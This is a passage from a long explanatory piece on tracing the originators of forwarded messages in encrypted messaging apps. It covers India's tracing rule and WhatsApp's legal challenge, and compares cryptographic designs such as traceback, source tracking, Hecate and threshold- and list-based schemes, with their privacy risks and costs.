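The Delhi High Court has been slow to rule. By 2024 it was hearing at least three challenges to the tracing requirement, according to the Internet Society. In March of that year, the Supreme Court sent the High Court further cases about the 2021 rules from other courts. At a hearing in April, WhatsApp's lawyer said the service would leave India if it had to break its encryption. Naregal reported that WhatsApp's petition was still pending in August 2026, more than five years after the company filed it.

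In one attempt to use the rule, a trial court in the north-eastern state of Tripura ordered WhatsApp in 2023 to identify the first originator of a fake resignation letter in the name of the state's chief minister, Manik Saha. WhatsApp appealed, and the Tripura High Court stayed the order. The case was very different from the lynchings of 2018. A forged letter may embarrass a politician, but treating it as a threat to public order requires a very broad reading of that phrase.

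In July 2026 the ministry moved to oppose WhatsApp's plan for usernames, citing impersonation, fraud and difficulties for investigators (Gupta, 2026, *MeitY plans common rules for messaging apps as it opposes WhatsApp usernames*). Usernames let people chat without showing each other their phone numbers. If Chitra used one, Dev could no longer give the police her number, and they would have to ask WhatsApp for it. This would make the first step of cooperative tracing harder. Usernames would not affect the search for Asha, because they do not connect one copy of a message with another.

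One of the ministry's concerns is "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as police officers and frighten victims into paying them. In November the Supreme Court told WhatsApp and similar services to explain how they propose to prevent such scams (Anjum, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures*). Finding a first originator would seldom help, because the fraudster usually contacts the victim directly. The victim already knows which account to report, and the police need to find the person behind it.

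### Brazil's bill and the Podchasov judgment

Brazil considered requiring forwarding records only for messages that spread widely. A bill on fake news that its Senate passed in June 2020 defined mass forwarding as more than five users sending the same message to groups or broadcast lists within fifteen days. For three months, messaging services would have kept records of who forwarded such a message, when they did so and how many people it reached. Access would have required a court order, and services would have had to destroy the records of messages that reached fewer than 1,000 users. This would have spared most private conversations from long-term records, but services cannot know in advance which messages will reach 1,000 users, so they would have had to start recording before a message reached that number. They would also have needed a way to recognise the same message under encryption.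 The records would have listed many people who had only forwarded a message, whereas India's rule requires services to identify only the first originator. The Internet Society objects that messages can go viral for good reasons, such as warning people of a storm, and notes that the proposal was not accepted.

In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the means to decrypt the communications of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused, saying that this would require a backdoor that would weaken encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order, and in February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private life in *Podchasov v. Russia*. The court accepted that decrypting end-to-end encrypted messages for a few suspects would mean weakening protection for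 all users, which it found disproportionate. Naregal applies the judgment to India, where it is not binding. The judgment supports WhatsApp's point that an order aimed at one person can require a change that affects everyone. But Russia demanded access to the contents of messages, which Rule 4(2) does not require, so an Indian court would still have to decide whether making every message traceable is a comparable intrusion.

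## Traceback and source tracking, two designs for forwarded messages

Both methods in the Indian dispute have a serious weakness. An originator tag is reliable only if the sender's app fills it in correctly, and a database of hashes lets the company look up everyone who sent a text it already knows. Cryptographers have designed two kinds of scheme to avoid these problems. In traceback, the platform stores a small encrypted record of every delivery, and when a user reports a message, the platform gets the keys to the records that lead back to the originator. In source tracking, the platform stores nothing, and each message carries its originator's name in a form only the platform can read. Both kinds of trace work without help from the people in the middle of the chain.

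### How traceback follows the chain

Tyagi and colleagues describe traceback as a linked list of encrypted pointers. The list is a series of records, each of which points back to the previous delivery of the same message. The platform cannot read a pointer without a key.

For every delivery, the sender's phone picks a new random tracing key and sends it to the recipient inside the encrypted message. The phone also sends the platform two values. The first is an identifier, F(K, m), where K is the tracing key, m is the text, and F is a keyed function such as the HMAC that Facebook uses for franking. The second is the pointer, the previous tracing key encrypted under the new one. Asha's message has no predecessor, so her phone encrypts a random dummy key, K0, instead.

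After the dairy warning has reached Dev, the platform's table contains these three rows, among millions of others:

| Delivery | Identifier | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Asha to Bilal | F(K1, m) | K0 encrypted under K1 |
| Bilal to Chitra | F(K2, m) | K1 encrypted under K2 |
| Chitra to Dev | F(K3, m) | K2 encrypted under K3 |

When Dev reports the warning, his phone sends the platform m and K3. The platform then unwinds the chain:

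1. It computes F(K3, m) and finds the third row, which shows that Chitra sent the message to Dev. It uses K3 to decrypt the pointer and obtains K2.
2. It computes F(K2, m), finds Bilal's delivery to Chitra, and obtains K1.
3. It computes F(K1, m), finds Asha's delivery to Bilal, and obtains K0.
4. It computes F(K0, m), which matches nothing in the table. The chain therefore began with Asha.

Until Dev reports the message, only the platform has the pointers, and it lacks the users' keys to unlock them. Dev holds K3, which would unlock the pointer to Bilal's delivery, but he never receives that pointer, so he cannot find out where Chitra got the message. The platform cannot tell that the three rows concern the same text, because each identifier uses a different key. The dummy key also makes Asha's row look like any other, so the platform cannot tell a new message from a forwarded one. After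 the report, the platform has keys only for the rows in this trace.

The identifiers also protect people from false reports. To blame Asha for a message she never sent, Dev would need to find a key and a different text that together produce an identifier already in the table, which is infeasible with a function like HMAC.

### From a path to a tree

The design described so far is path traceback, which identifies the people between the originator and the person who reported the message. Tyagi and colleagues wanted platforms to be able to ban fake accounts that spread misinformation and to notify everyone who had received it. A path is not enough to notify everyone. If Bilal also forwarded the warning to twenty members of his cricket club, Dev's report would not lead the platform to any of them.

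Their second scheme, tree traceback, adds forward pointers, so Bilal's record leads back to Asha and on to Chitra and each member of the club. The platform can go back to the first message and then follow every branch. The scheme uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches one short secret into a long series of random-looking values, and secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. A generator suits the task because nobody knows in advance how many times Bilal will forward the message.

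If the warning about the dairy's milk is false, tree traceback would let the platform send a correction to everyone who saw it. But the same procedure, applied to the strike leaflet, gives the platform a list of every worker who received the leaflet through the forward button, including those who deleted it unread.

### Two terabytes a month or 3.6 a day

Tyagi and colleagues implemented both versions in fewer than 500 lines of code. A phone's software could create or check the tracing data in less than 50 microseconds (millionths of a second). The server needed less than 100 microseconds for each message in a trace, so it could trace a chain of a thousand messages in under a tenth of a second.

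Storage is the larger burden. The platform has to keep less than 100 bytes for each message, which Tyagi and colleagues estimated would come to about 2 terabytes a month, assuming a billion messages a day. Peale and colleagues, who proposed source tracking as an alternative, estimated that traceback would need 3.6 terabytes a day, assuming 100 billion messages a day, which is roughly WhatsApp's volume. The estimates differ mainly because of the assumed volumes. The first works out at about 67 bytes a message and the second uses 36, so at WhatsApp's volume traceback would need between 100 and 200 terabytes for each month of records.

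Nearly all of those records would concern messages that nobody reports. The platform cannot discard them early, because it doesn't know whether a recipient still has the message and might report it. Tyagi and colleagues suggest keeping only the records from a recent period. This limits storage, but it can change the result of a trace. Suppose the platform keeps records for a month, Asha sends her warning in January, and Bilal forwards it in March. When the platform looks for Asha's record, it will find nothing, just as it would at the true start of a chain. Unless it allows for expired records, it will mistake Bilal for the originator.

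### Source tracking and the sealed name

Peale and colleagues object that traceback discloses too much if the aim is only to find the source. They give the example of a journalist who reports a piece of misinformation to the platform. Traceback would identify the person who forwarded it to the journalist, and that person may be a confidential contact. Source tracking would identify only the account that first sent it.

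They begin with a deliberately inadequate design, similar to Kamakoti's open tag, in which the sender's app puts the sender's name inside the encrypted message. Every recipient could read the name, and a dishonest one could change it. In their own scheme, the platform writes the name, since it already knows which account is sending. The scheme also uses a commitment, a value that fixes a text without revealing it. Anyone who later learns the text and the random number used to make the commitment can check that they match it.

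On the shared chain, the simpler of their two constructions works like this:

1. Asha's phone computes a commitment to her message and sends it to the platform. The text and the random number travel to Bilal inside the encrypted message.
2. The platform encrypts Asha's name under a key that only it holds. It can include other information, such as the time. It then signs the commitment and the sealed name together, and delivers the result to Bilal with the message.
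3. Bilal's phone checks the platform's signature and checks that the commitment matches the text. If either check fails, it rejects the message. Otherwise it stores the commitment, the random number, the sealed name and the signature, which together form a token.
4. When Bilal forwards the message to Chitra, his phone puts Asha's token inside the encrypted message, where the platform can't see it. It also sends the platform a commitment to an empty message.
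5. The platform cannot tell that this commitment is empty, so it seals and signs Bilal's name as usual. Chitra's phone sees that Bilal's commitment is empty and checks Asha's token instead. The same thing happens when Chitra forwards the message to Dev.
6. If Dev reports the message, his phone sends the text and Asha's token to the platform, which checks them and decrypts her name.

The empty commitment in step 4 hides that Bilal is forwarding something. For the same reason, the app pads new messages to the same length as forwarded ones.

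This design removes the main weakness of Kamakoti's proposal. Asha's altered app can't substitute her neighbour's name, because the app never writes the name. Chitra can't attach Asha's token to a different text, because the platform's signature covers the commitment to the original one. The token contains nothing about Bilal or Chitra, so the platform doesn't learn that they forwarded the message, even after Dev reports it.

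If the report leaks to the dairy's lawyers, they can verify the platform's signature but can't open the sealed name, so they have no proof that the name is Asha's. As with franking, the platform could still frame her. Peale and colleagues guarantee unforgeability only against users. They explain that preventing the platform from forging reports would conflict with deniability, because a report that even the platform could not have faked would also convince outsiders.

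### Two copies of the same message

Asha's token stays the same at every step, which reveals a little to recipients. If Dev receives the warning from Chitra and later from a colleague, he can compare the tokens to tell whether the two copies descend from the same original message or began separately, even if the wording is identical.

Peale and colleagues use the term "forwarding tree" for the set of people a message reaches by forwarding, with the originator at the root. A scheme has tree-linkable confidentiality if a recipient can tell whether two identical texts came from the same tree but can learn nothing else about their history. It has tree-unlinkable confidentiality if the recipient can't tell even that.

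The formal definition is a game. An attacker chooses two messages that the same honest user has received. The messages have the same text but may have different histories. The user forwards one of them to the attacker, who has to guess which it was. The scheme passes if no feasible attacker can do noticeably better than chance. The tree-linkable version of the game rules out pairs in which the attacker could win by recognising a tree it had seen before.

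The distinction matters in an example from Peale and colleagues, in which a malicious insider at the messaging company sends the same text separately to Bilal and to Chitra. The two messages have different tokens. Bilal forwards his copy to a friend, who reports it. From the token in the report, the insider can tell that it was Bilal's copy, and therefore that Bilal forwarded it. Source tracking is supposed to protect forwarders from this kind of exposure.

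Their second construction prevents the comparison by changing the token at every step. When Bilal receives the message, his phone scrambles the sealed name again, so that it looks different but still decrypts to Asha's. His phone then sends the platform a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new token has the same content as the old one without revealing that content. The platform certifies the new token by replying with a fresh authentication code on the hidden values. Peale and colleagues adapted these techniques from the system that Signal uses for private groups.

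Even with this construction, the platform can still add a distinctive detail to each original message. Peale and colleagues acknowledge that the platform could use such details to tell trees apart once somebody reports a message. An insider who saw an exact sending time in the report could still work out that it was Bilal's copy. To hide forwarders from the company's own staff, the platform must therefore also record only a rough time, or none. Peale and colleagues think the simpler scheme is enough for most purposes.

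### What the schemes cost to run

Peale and colleagues tested both constructions on a desktop processor, with one-kilobyte messages and a standard implementation of Signal's encryption. Without tracking, sending a message took 175 microseconds of computation and receiving one took 116. The table shows what each scheme adds, along with their figures for path traceback.

| | Path traceback | Source tracking, tree-linkable | Source tracking, tree-unlinkable |
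|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to send | Under 8 microseconds | 26 microseconds | About 2.5 milliseconds |
| Extra time to receive a forwarded message | Under 2 microseconds | 121 microseconds | About 6.2 milliseconds |
| Time to trace a report | About 90 microseconds per link | 57 microseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Extra data when sending | 64 bytes | 256 bytes | 712 bytes |
| Extra data when receiving | 48 bytes | 320 bytes | 1,688 bytes |
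| Platform storage per message | 36 bytes | None | None |

No user would notice a delay of six milliseconds. The difference matters more to the platform. Its servers spend 20 microseconds on each message in the tree-linkable scheme and 4.1 milliseconds in the tree-unlinkable one. At 100 billion messages a day, the first would occupy about 23 processor cores full-time, and the second about 4,700.

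Source tracking also needs less platform storage than traceback but more traffic. At the same volume, the tree-linkable scheme would add about 58 terabytes a day to what phones send and receive, compared with about 11 for traceback. The platform doesn't have to keep any of this data, though each phone needs to store 128 bytes for every message its owner might report. This is better for privacy because the tokens stay on the phones of people who already have the messages. Traceback leaves the platform with a permanent or rolling archive of data about everyone's messages, which somebody could steal or demand.

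### Hecate and services that hide the sender

Both designs rely on the platform knowing who is sending each message. Signal's sealed sender feature hides the sender's identity from Signal's servers. A platform that doesn't know a message came from Asha can't seal her name or record her delivery to Bilal.

*Hecate* (Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, 2022) solved this by having users collect tokens in advance. Asha's phone identifies itself to a moderator, which may be the company that runs the service or a separate organisation. The moderator gives it a batch of tokens, each containing Asha's identity in a form that only the moderator can decrypt. When she later writes to Bilal, her phone puts one token inside the encrypted message and sends the message anonymously. Bilal's phone checks the token, and if he forwards the message, the token goes with it. If Dev reports it, the moderator decrypts the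 token and finds Asha's name.

The moderator therefore knows that Asha has collected tokens but not when or to whom she sends messages. Issa (2022), in *Towards secure computation for people*, recommends that phones fetch tokens in batches, for example at night while they are charging. If Asha's phone requested a token just before each message, someone watching the network could link the request to the anonymous message that followed.

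Collecting tokens in advance creates a new risk because a thief could steal them. Suppose somebody briefly takes control of Asha's phone. After she has secured it again, the thief should not be able to send new messages that a trace would attribute to her. Issa calls this protection backward security and says that Hecate was the first scheme of its kind to define it formally. Bilal might notice something wrong in his own encrypted conversation with Asha, but Chitra and Dev cannot make that check because they see only a forwarded token. In Hecate, the platform timestamps each message to help distinguish old tokens from new ones. The moderator has to trust the platform only to get the time right.

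Asymmetric message franking, an earlier method for reporting messages from hidden senders, required each sender to produce a zero-knowledge proof and did not easily extend to forwarded messages. Hecate supports forwarding and uses only a few standard operations. Issa added it to a Signal client and found the extra delay imperceptible. Hecate does not hide whether two copies of a message belong to the same forwarding tree. At the time, only the slower construction by Peale and colleagues hid this.

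Hecate preserves a sender's anonymity only until somebody reports the message. This is a bigger change for a service that hides its users from its own servers than for WhatsApp, which already knows who messages whom. Issa acknowledges that a moderator could abuse its power or be coerced. The dissertation takes no position on whether services should adopt such schemes, but argues that policymakers who don't know what is technically possible may choose something worse.

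### Copying a message and cutting the chain

All three designs track only messages sent with the app's forward button, so a trace ends with anyone who retypes the message or pastes it into a new one, as it does with Kamakoti's tag. Many people do this without meaning to hide anything, such as when they save a picture and upload it again, or paste in something they read on another app. If fifty people copy the dairy warning independently, there are fifty trees and fifty originators.

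Better cryptography can't easily fix this. To connect Chitra's new message with Asha's old one, the platform would have to detect that they have the same text, which encryption is meant to prevent. India's proposed hash database would find the earlier copy because it would let the company match everyone's messages. Traceback and source tracking can't find it because they keep unreported messages confidential.

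Someone can also break the chain deliberately, but they then take the blame as its source. In traceback, Chitra's altered app could send the platform a useless pointer instead of the one that leads to Bilal, and Dev's phone couldn't detect the change because it has no access to the pointer. In source tracking, Chitra can discard Asha's token only by sending the message as her own.

This gives ordinary forwarders a reason to leave the tracing data alone, but it only weakly deters someone using an account that can't be connected to them. Matthew Green doubted that tracing would catch any criminal who took even modest steps to avoid it, and these designs don't address that objection. They do prevent a cheat from shifting the blame onto an innocent stranger. Under traceback, source tracking or Hecate, Asha can at most make the trace stop at herself or at someone who actually sent the message.

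### Exposing a stranger with one report

Unlike franking, traceback and source tracking let Dev expose Asha, someone he has had no contact with. Peale and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than copying. They say it is fundamental to what the schemes do, and that anyone considering one should weigh the benefit to moderation against the risk to privacy.

Wang and colleagues point out that traceback, source tracking and Hecate allow a trace of any reported message, whether it is abusive or innocuous. If one worker at the factory reports the strike leaflet, source tracking gives the platform the organiser's account, and traceback also gives it the accounts of the workers who forwarded the leaflet. The worker who reported it would not see the result, but the employer might obtain it through a court order or a friend at the platform.

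Green criticised traceback on these grounds in 2021, during the dispute between WhatsApp and the Indian government. Governments said they wanted to find originators, but the scheme would also identify everyone on the path, and he thought this would lead to the persecution of innocent people who had only forwarded something. He compared the scheme to key escrow, in which users must give copies of their keys to a third party in case the authorities need them. With traceback, the platform holds an encrypted record of every delivery, and the police need only one account that received the message to start unlocking the records. Green thought that even a system that named only originators would come close to mass surveillance.

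He also objected to how the research had divided up the problem. In his view, cryptographers have known for decades how to give the authorities access to encrypted messages, and the unsolved scientific problem is how to prevent abuse of that access. He asked researchers to stop designing surveillance systems without restrictions and leaving those restrictions to later papers.

Tyagi and colleagues had themselves asked, when presenting the scheme, whether people could abuse tracing "to silence socially valuable content", and listed ways of limiting this as future work. They suggested allowing a trace only after a certain number of reports, or only after moderators had reviewed the content and reached a decision. Their scheme was for a platform's moderators, who would act on complaints from users, while Green was considering what the police could do with it.

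The difference in purpose does little to weaken Green's criticism, because the scheme works the same way whoever is asking. Requiring moderators to decide first would be sensible, but the cryptography in traceback does not enforce it. Dev's report contains both the text and K3, so the platform can trace the chain before anyone has read the message. Users would have to trust the company to follow its own rule and to resist a government that wanted it to break that rule.

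Source tracking, published later the same year, answers the part of Green's criticism about innocent forwarders. It identifies the originator without naming Bilal or Chitra and without trusting the originator's app, so exposing the whole path was never necessary for the purpose that governments gave. But one report of any message is still enough to identify Asha, which was the other part of Green's criticism. Green later worked on that problem as a co-author of the scheme by Branco and colleagues, which traces only messages with a long forwarding path.

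## Schemes that limit which messages can be traced

Source tracking hides Bilal and Chitra, but a single report is still enough to identify Asha, whatever she wrote. *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging* (Bell and Eskandarian, 2024) gives the example of a message announcing a protest, which any recipient could report to expose the organiser. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) describes a government agent who receives a leak and files one complaint to find the leaker. Moderators could review complaints before tracing anyone, but Liu and colleagues doubt that moderators could keep up with the volume.

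Since Matthew Green called for restrictions on tracing in *Thinking about traceability*, several groups have designed schemes that include them. Some schemes let the platform trace a message only if enough people complain about it, others only if it is on a list of banned content or has been forwarded many times.

### Counting complaints in secret

Liu and colleagues observe that a rumour has to reach many people to do much harm, and that many of them will probably complain. A leak usually goes to only a few people. Their system, FACTS, therefore identifies the originator only after many complaints about the same message.

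The difficulty is counting the complaints without telling the platform what they are about. Encrypting a separate counter for each message would not be enough, because the platform could watch which counter each user updated and so learn how many complaints each message had. FACTS mixes all the counters together in one public table of bits, which all start at zero:

1. When Asha sends her warning, the platform seals her name in a tag that travels with the message, much as in source tracking. The tag determines a random set of positions in the table, which only people who have received the message can work out.
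2. Each user also has a fixed random set of positions. The platform knows these, and lets users change bits only in their own set.
3. To complain, Dev's phone looks for a zero at a position that is in both his set and the message's, and asks the platform to change it to a one. If there isn't one, the phone picks another zero from Dev's set, so the platform sees the same kind of request either way.
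4. The phone counts the ones at the message's positions. If there are enough, it sends the message and the tag to the platform, which opens Asha's name.

Suppose the platform plans for a million complaints before it clears the table, and wants a threshold of 1,000. The formulas that Liu and colleagues derive give a table of 96 million bits, or 12 megabytes, with 7,409 positions for each message and 47,310 for each user. A user and a message then share an average of between three and four positions, and at least 95% of complaints add a one in the right place. A million complaints about other messages would also fill about 77 of the warning's 7,409 positions by chance. The phone accounts for both effects when it sets the number of ones required.

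The count is still approximate. With these settings, a check has less than one chance in a thousand of mistakenly triggering a trace on a message with 790 complaints, or of failing to trigger one on a message with 1,174. The errors matter more when the threshold is low, so Liu and colleagues recommend thresholds in the hundreds or above. Clearing the table also resets every count, so a rumour that spreads slowly might never reach the threshold.

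FACTS does not hide who complains. If Asha sends Bilal a message and he files a complaint a moment later, the platform can guess which message he means but can't be certain.

### An exact count with two organisations

Bell and Eskandarian replaced the approximate count with an exact one by adding a second organisation, an outside moderator. Dev's phone sends his encrypted report to the platform, which knows that he has reported something but cannot read the report. The platform collects reports from many users, shuffles them and passes them to the moderator in batches. The moderator can decrypt a fingerprint of each report, which is enough to count how many concern the same message, but it does not know who sent the reports or what the message says.

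If Dev reports the warning twice, both reports produce the same duplicate tag, and the moderator discards the second. FACTS has no such check. It limits how many complaints a user can file in total, but a dishonest user who shares several positions with a message could be counted more than once towards its threshold.

When the count reaches the threshold, the moderator sends the platform the sealed tracing data and a proof that enough people reported the message. Only the platform can open the data. An honest platform will therefore not act on a count the moderator has invented. Phones can also send occasional fake reports, so the platform cannot be sure that a user who files a report has a real complaint.

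The scheme works with the simpler form of source tracking and with Hecate. It does not work with traceback, because traceback uses a different key for every delivery and the moderator would have no common fingerprint to count. The scheme does not change how the platform delivers messages, and reporting a message and checking a report each take less than a millisecond of computation.

### False reporters and a dishonest platform

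A threshold fails if enough people report a message dishonestly. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a factory's managers want to know who wrote the strike leaflet. They need one worker who has received it and is willing to forward it to 50 accounts that the managers control, so that they can report it from each one. Bell and Eskandarian leave preventing fake accounts to other systems, and point out that a threshold makes those systems more important. Until now, platforms have used such systems mainly against bullying and misinformation. With a threshold, the systems would also have to protect the anonymity of people whose messages are reported, so attackers would have another reason to get round them.

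Liu and colleagues suggest that a person should review a traced message before the platform acts on it. That could save the organiser's account from suspension, but by then the platform would already know whose account it was.

The platform could cheat even more easily. Wang and colleagues point out that it could create as many false recipients as it liked, a weakness they consider inherent in any reporting threshold. It might not need them, because in both schemes every copy of Asha's message comes with her name in a form that the platform can open by itself. The threshold applies only to reports that go through the proper procedure. If Dev gives the platform his copy and its tag directly, the platform can learn Asha's name before the threshold is reached.

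Bell and Eskandarian acknowledge that a government could compel the platform to identify a sender after a report from just one device that the government controlled. They say their system does not make senders any more anonymous than ordinary source tracking does, but reduces "accidental or spurious abuse" by individual users. It would protect the strike organiser from an annoyed colleague, but not from a platform that had an informer among the workers.

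Splitting the work between two organisations has a similar limit, because one report is enough again if the platform and the moderator collude. Bell and Eskandarian cite two large systems that already rely on organisations not colluding, one for collecting usage data from Firefox and one for measuring how well Covid-19 exposure notifications worked. They acknowledge that much less was at stake there than in messaging, where exposure can lead to dissidents being persecuted or even executed.

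### Tracing only listed content

*End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* (Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter limit. The platform can identify a message's originator only if the message is on a list fixed in advance, such as one of known images of child sexual abuse. For any other message, the platform cannot identify the originator even if a recipient hands over everything on their phone.

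The scheme builds on a protocol that Apple designed in 2021 to detect such images in people's photo libraries, a plan the company later dropped. It uses a form of arithmetic in which raising a number to a secret power is easy but working out the power from the result is infeasible. With a single item, x, on the list, it works like this:

1. The platform chooses a secret number, α, and publishes A = g^α and B = H(x)^α. Here g is a fixed public number, and H is a hash function that converts a message or picture into a number of the same kind. B does not reveal what x is.
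2. Asha's phone, which is sending a message y, chooses two random numbers, β and γ. It computes Q = g^β · H(y)^γ and S = A^β · B^γ. It encrypts her identity with S as the key, and attaches Q and the encrypted identity to the message.
3. If somebody reports the message, the platform computes Q^α. If y is the listed item, this equals S, and the platform can decrypt Asha's identity. If y is anything else, S looks like a random number to the platform, which has no way to compute it.

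Asha's phone follows the same steps for every message and cannot determine whether a message is on the list. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it encrypted a genuine identity correctly, so other phones can reject a message with false tracing data. For a longer list, the platform publishes a value for each item, plus some dummy values. Asha's phone selects two of these values by hashing the message and uses only those, so sending takes no longer as the list grows.

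Bartusek and colleagues made the opposite choice from Peale and colleagues about deniability. They wanted the platform to be able to convince the police of who originated an illegal image, but the accusation is so serious that they also wanted to prevent the platform from framing anyone. Their scheme therefore produces evidence that even the platform cannot forge, so the originator cannot plausibly deny originating the image.

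### Poisoned lists and late additions

All of this protection depends on what is on the list. Apple's protocol limited the number of items but let the company choose them. Bartusek and colleagues also found a gap in the protocol's security proof that could let a dishonest company include many more items than an honest one would. They closed the gap and added an outside authority, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Users' phones can check that the authority has approved everything on the company's list, without learning what the items are.

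This moves trust from the platform to the authority, as Bartusek and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues describe the risks. A dishonest authority could secretly add innocent content, such as the strike leaflet, to a list of abuse images. The phones' check would still succeed, because it shows only that the authority approved the entry. An honest authority could not easily prove that its list contained only abuse images, because showing them to people would spread the abuse. A corrupted list also affects every user at once, whereas false reporters first have to get a copy of the message.

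Bartusek and colleagues suggest using several authorities and tracing only items that all of them have listed. To add the leaflet, an attacker would then have to corrupt the platform and every authority while they were generating the keys. Another risk is that somebody might construct a harmless picture with the same fingerprint as a listed one, because such lists use fingerprints designed to recognise images after small changes.

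The other weakness is that the platform can trace a message only if the authority listed it before it was sent. Asha's phone encrypts her identity using the list in force when she sends the message. If the authority lists her dairy warning a week later, the platform still cannot trace the copies already circulating, because forwarded copies keep the original tracing data. Wang and colleagues consider this a serious limit, since authorities typically list a message only after it has begun to spread.

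Bartusek and colleagues confine their scheme to illegal content partly because new false stories appear constantly and it is unclear who has the authority to define misinformation. The scheme could have traced the rumours behind the 2018 lynchings in India only if somebody had listed them beforehand. The researchers discuss making the list apply to earlier messages, but related research suggests that this might require cryptography that is currently very inefficient. Ordinary updates are also awkward, because sending only the changes could reveal which entries are dummies. The simplest method is to regenerate the whole list and distribute it with a software update.

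### One report and three layers

Wang and colleagues combine a threshold with a list and add human or automated review. The platform collects reports, a regulator comparable to NCMEC keeps the list, and a moderator checks what the regulator has flagged, much as the Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions.

When Asha sends her warning, her phone encrypts her identity in three layers, one for each organisation. The phone chooses a random number, r, and multiplies her identity key by the three organisations' public keys, each raised to the power r. Each organisation can divide out only its own part. The phone also attaches an anonymous token from the platform, which shows that she is a registered user, and a proof that the token, the encrypted identity and the message belong together. Bilal's phone rejects the message if the proof is wrong. When he forwards the message, his phone passes on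 Asha's tracing data unchanged.

Suppose the threshold is 20 reports, and the regulator has listed the warning as a dangerous falsehood. Dev's report then goes through these steps:

1. Dev's phone encrypts the message and its tracing data so that only the regulator can open them, and only if the message is on its current list. The phone adds an outer layer of encryption to the package and sends it to the platform with one share of the key to that outer layer. It includes an anonymous proof that Dev is a registered user and a tag that exposes duplicate reports.
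2. When the platform has shares from 20 different users, it can reconstruct the key and remove the outer layer. It cannot read the package inside, which it sends to the regulator. All three layers around Asha's identity are still in place.
3. The regulator opens the package, which is possible because the warning is on its list. It removes the first layer from Asha's identity and passes the result to the moderator.
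4. The moderator reads the message and decides whether it is really harmful. If so, it removes the second layer and sends the result to the platform. Otherwise the trace ends there.
5. The platform removes the last layer and looks up the identity key in its register of users, which gives it Asha's account.

The regulator and the moderator must each prove that they removed their layer correctly, so neither can replace Asha's identity with someone else's. They learn what the message says but not who originated it. The platform learns that Asha originated it, but not who reported her.

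This design reduces the timing problem because it applies the list when somebody reports a message, not when Asha sends it, so the regulator can list a rumour that is already spreading. But reports made before the listing remain unreadable, because the phones encrypted them using the old list. The regulator also can't read reports about unlisted messages, so it has to hear about new rumours some other way.

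### Why one participant has to be honest

The scheme's main guarantee is that nobody can abuse tracing as long as one participant is honest, even if all the others collude. Wang and colleagues count the platform, the regulator, the moderator and the recipients as the four participants. An honest regulator keeps innocent messages off the list, and an honest moderator refuses to pass them on. An honest platform keeps the last layer in place, so the others cannot identify the originator. Honest recipients submit only one share each, so the three dishonest organisations cannot collect enough shares to open a report.

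The last of these protections is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on every recipient being honest. If the three organisations collude, a single dishonest recipient can give them Asha's message with its tracing data, and together they can remove the three layers. A leaflet that has reached hundreds of workers probably has at least one such recipient.

Wang and colleagues call a message innocent if it fails any of the three rules, and define abuse as any leak of information about an innocent message. By this definition, tracing the organiser is not abuse if 20 people report the strike leaflet, the regulator lists it and the moderator agrees that it is harmful. The cryptography can make the three organisations follow the procedure, but not judge fairly. The organisations may also lack independence in practice. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier schemes with several servers because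 one company often runs them all, and three separate organisations that answer to the same government could raise a similar problem.

Ideally, a scheme would prevent abuse even if everyone except the originator, Asha, were dishonest. Wang and colleagues argue that this is infeasible. If tracing required Asha's help, she could escape it by refusing, so the other participants must together have everything they need to identify her. If they all collude, they can therefore trace any message she originates.

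The argument is informal, and the scheme by Bartusek and colleagues is a partial exception. Once their list is fixed, even the platform, the authority and all the recipients together can't trace a message that is not on it. To trace it, they would have had to foresee it when the list was made. The argument is convincing for any scheme that must trace content people judge harmful only after someone has sent it, which is usually the case with viral rumours.

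### What the extra checks cost

Wang and colleagues compared their scheme with earlier ones, using one-kilobyte messages. They left out the threshold schemes, whose main overhead comes from handling reports.

| | Extra data when sending | Extra computation per message |
|---|---|---|
| Source tracking, tree-linkable | 256 bytes | 0.14 to 0.22 milliseconds |
| Hecate | 380 bytes | 0.22 milliseconds |
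| Blocklist (Bartusek and colleagues) | 2,304 bytes | 13.5 milliseconds |
| Divided authority (Wang and colleagues) | 614 bytes | 1.25 milliseconds |

They also added the sending and receiving steps to a Signal client and sent messages through Signal's own servers. The average time for a message to get from one user to another rose from 77.9 to 80.4 milliseconds, a difference nobody would notice. The platform does no extra work when it delivers a message, which is a considerable advantage for a service of WhatsApp's size.

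Reports use more resources, but they are much rarer. Each one takes a phone about 1.5 milliseconds to prepare and adds up to 1,708 bytes. Combining 20 reports takes the platform about 6 milliseconds, and combining 60 takes 53 milliseconds. The regulator, the moderator and the platform each then take less than a millisecond to remove their layer.

The list is the largest burden. With 10 million items, the regulator needs almost five minutes to encode it, and every user's phone has to store 320 megabytes. Wang and colleagues suggest distributing a complete new list with software updates, perhaps every two months, and sending additions in between. Storing a list that the owner can't read might be hard to justify on a cheap phone with little space.

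### Tracing only after many forwards

Lists and reviews require somebody to decide what is harmful. Branco and colleagues avoid this with hop tracking signatures, which make tracing depend on how far a message has travelled. Each time someone passes the message on, it makes one hop, so the dairy warning has made three by the time it reaches Dev. The platform can identify the originator only if the forwarding path is long, and everyone else remains anonymous. Branco and colleagues define this protection against a malicious server, which the threshold schemes cannot fully resist.

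The method has two thresholds. Up to the anonymity threshold, the originator cannot be identified. From the tracing threshold onwards, a trace must succeed. Ideally the two would be one hop apart, so that Asha might be anonymous at 10 hops and traceable at 11. Branco and colleagues proved that this is impossible with compact signatures, which stay the same size however long the path becomes, so the data attached to the message would have to grow as people forward it.

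The signature itself has to keep Asha's name hidden on short paths and make it available on long ones. A simple counter would take up only a few bytes, but it could not enforce this. If Asha's name travelled beside the counter in a form that the server could open, a dishonest server could ignore the count and open the name after one hop.

A wider gap between the thresholds makes compact signatures possible. For example, Asha might be anonymous up to 10 hops and traceable from 20. Between those points, neither her anonymity nor the platform's ability to trace her would be guaranteed. The construction uses streaming algorithms, which process a long sequence while storing only a small summary of it. Such summaries are often approximate, which helps explain why a gap makes the problem easier. The construction also relies on strong cryptographic assumptions, and so far it is more a demonstration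 of what is possible than a design for an app.

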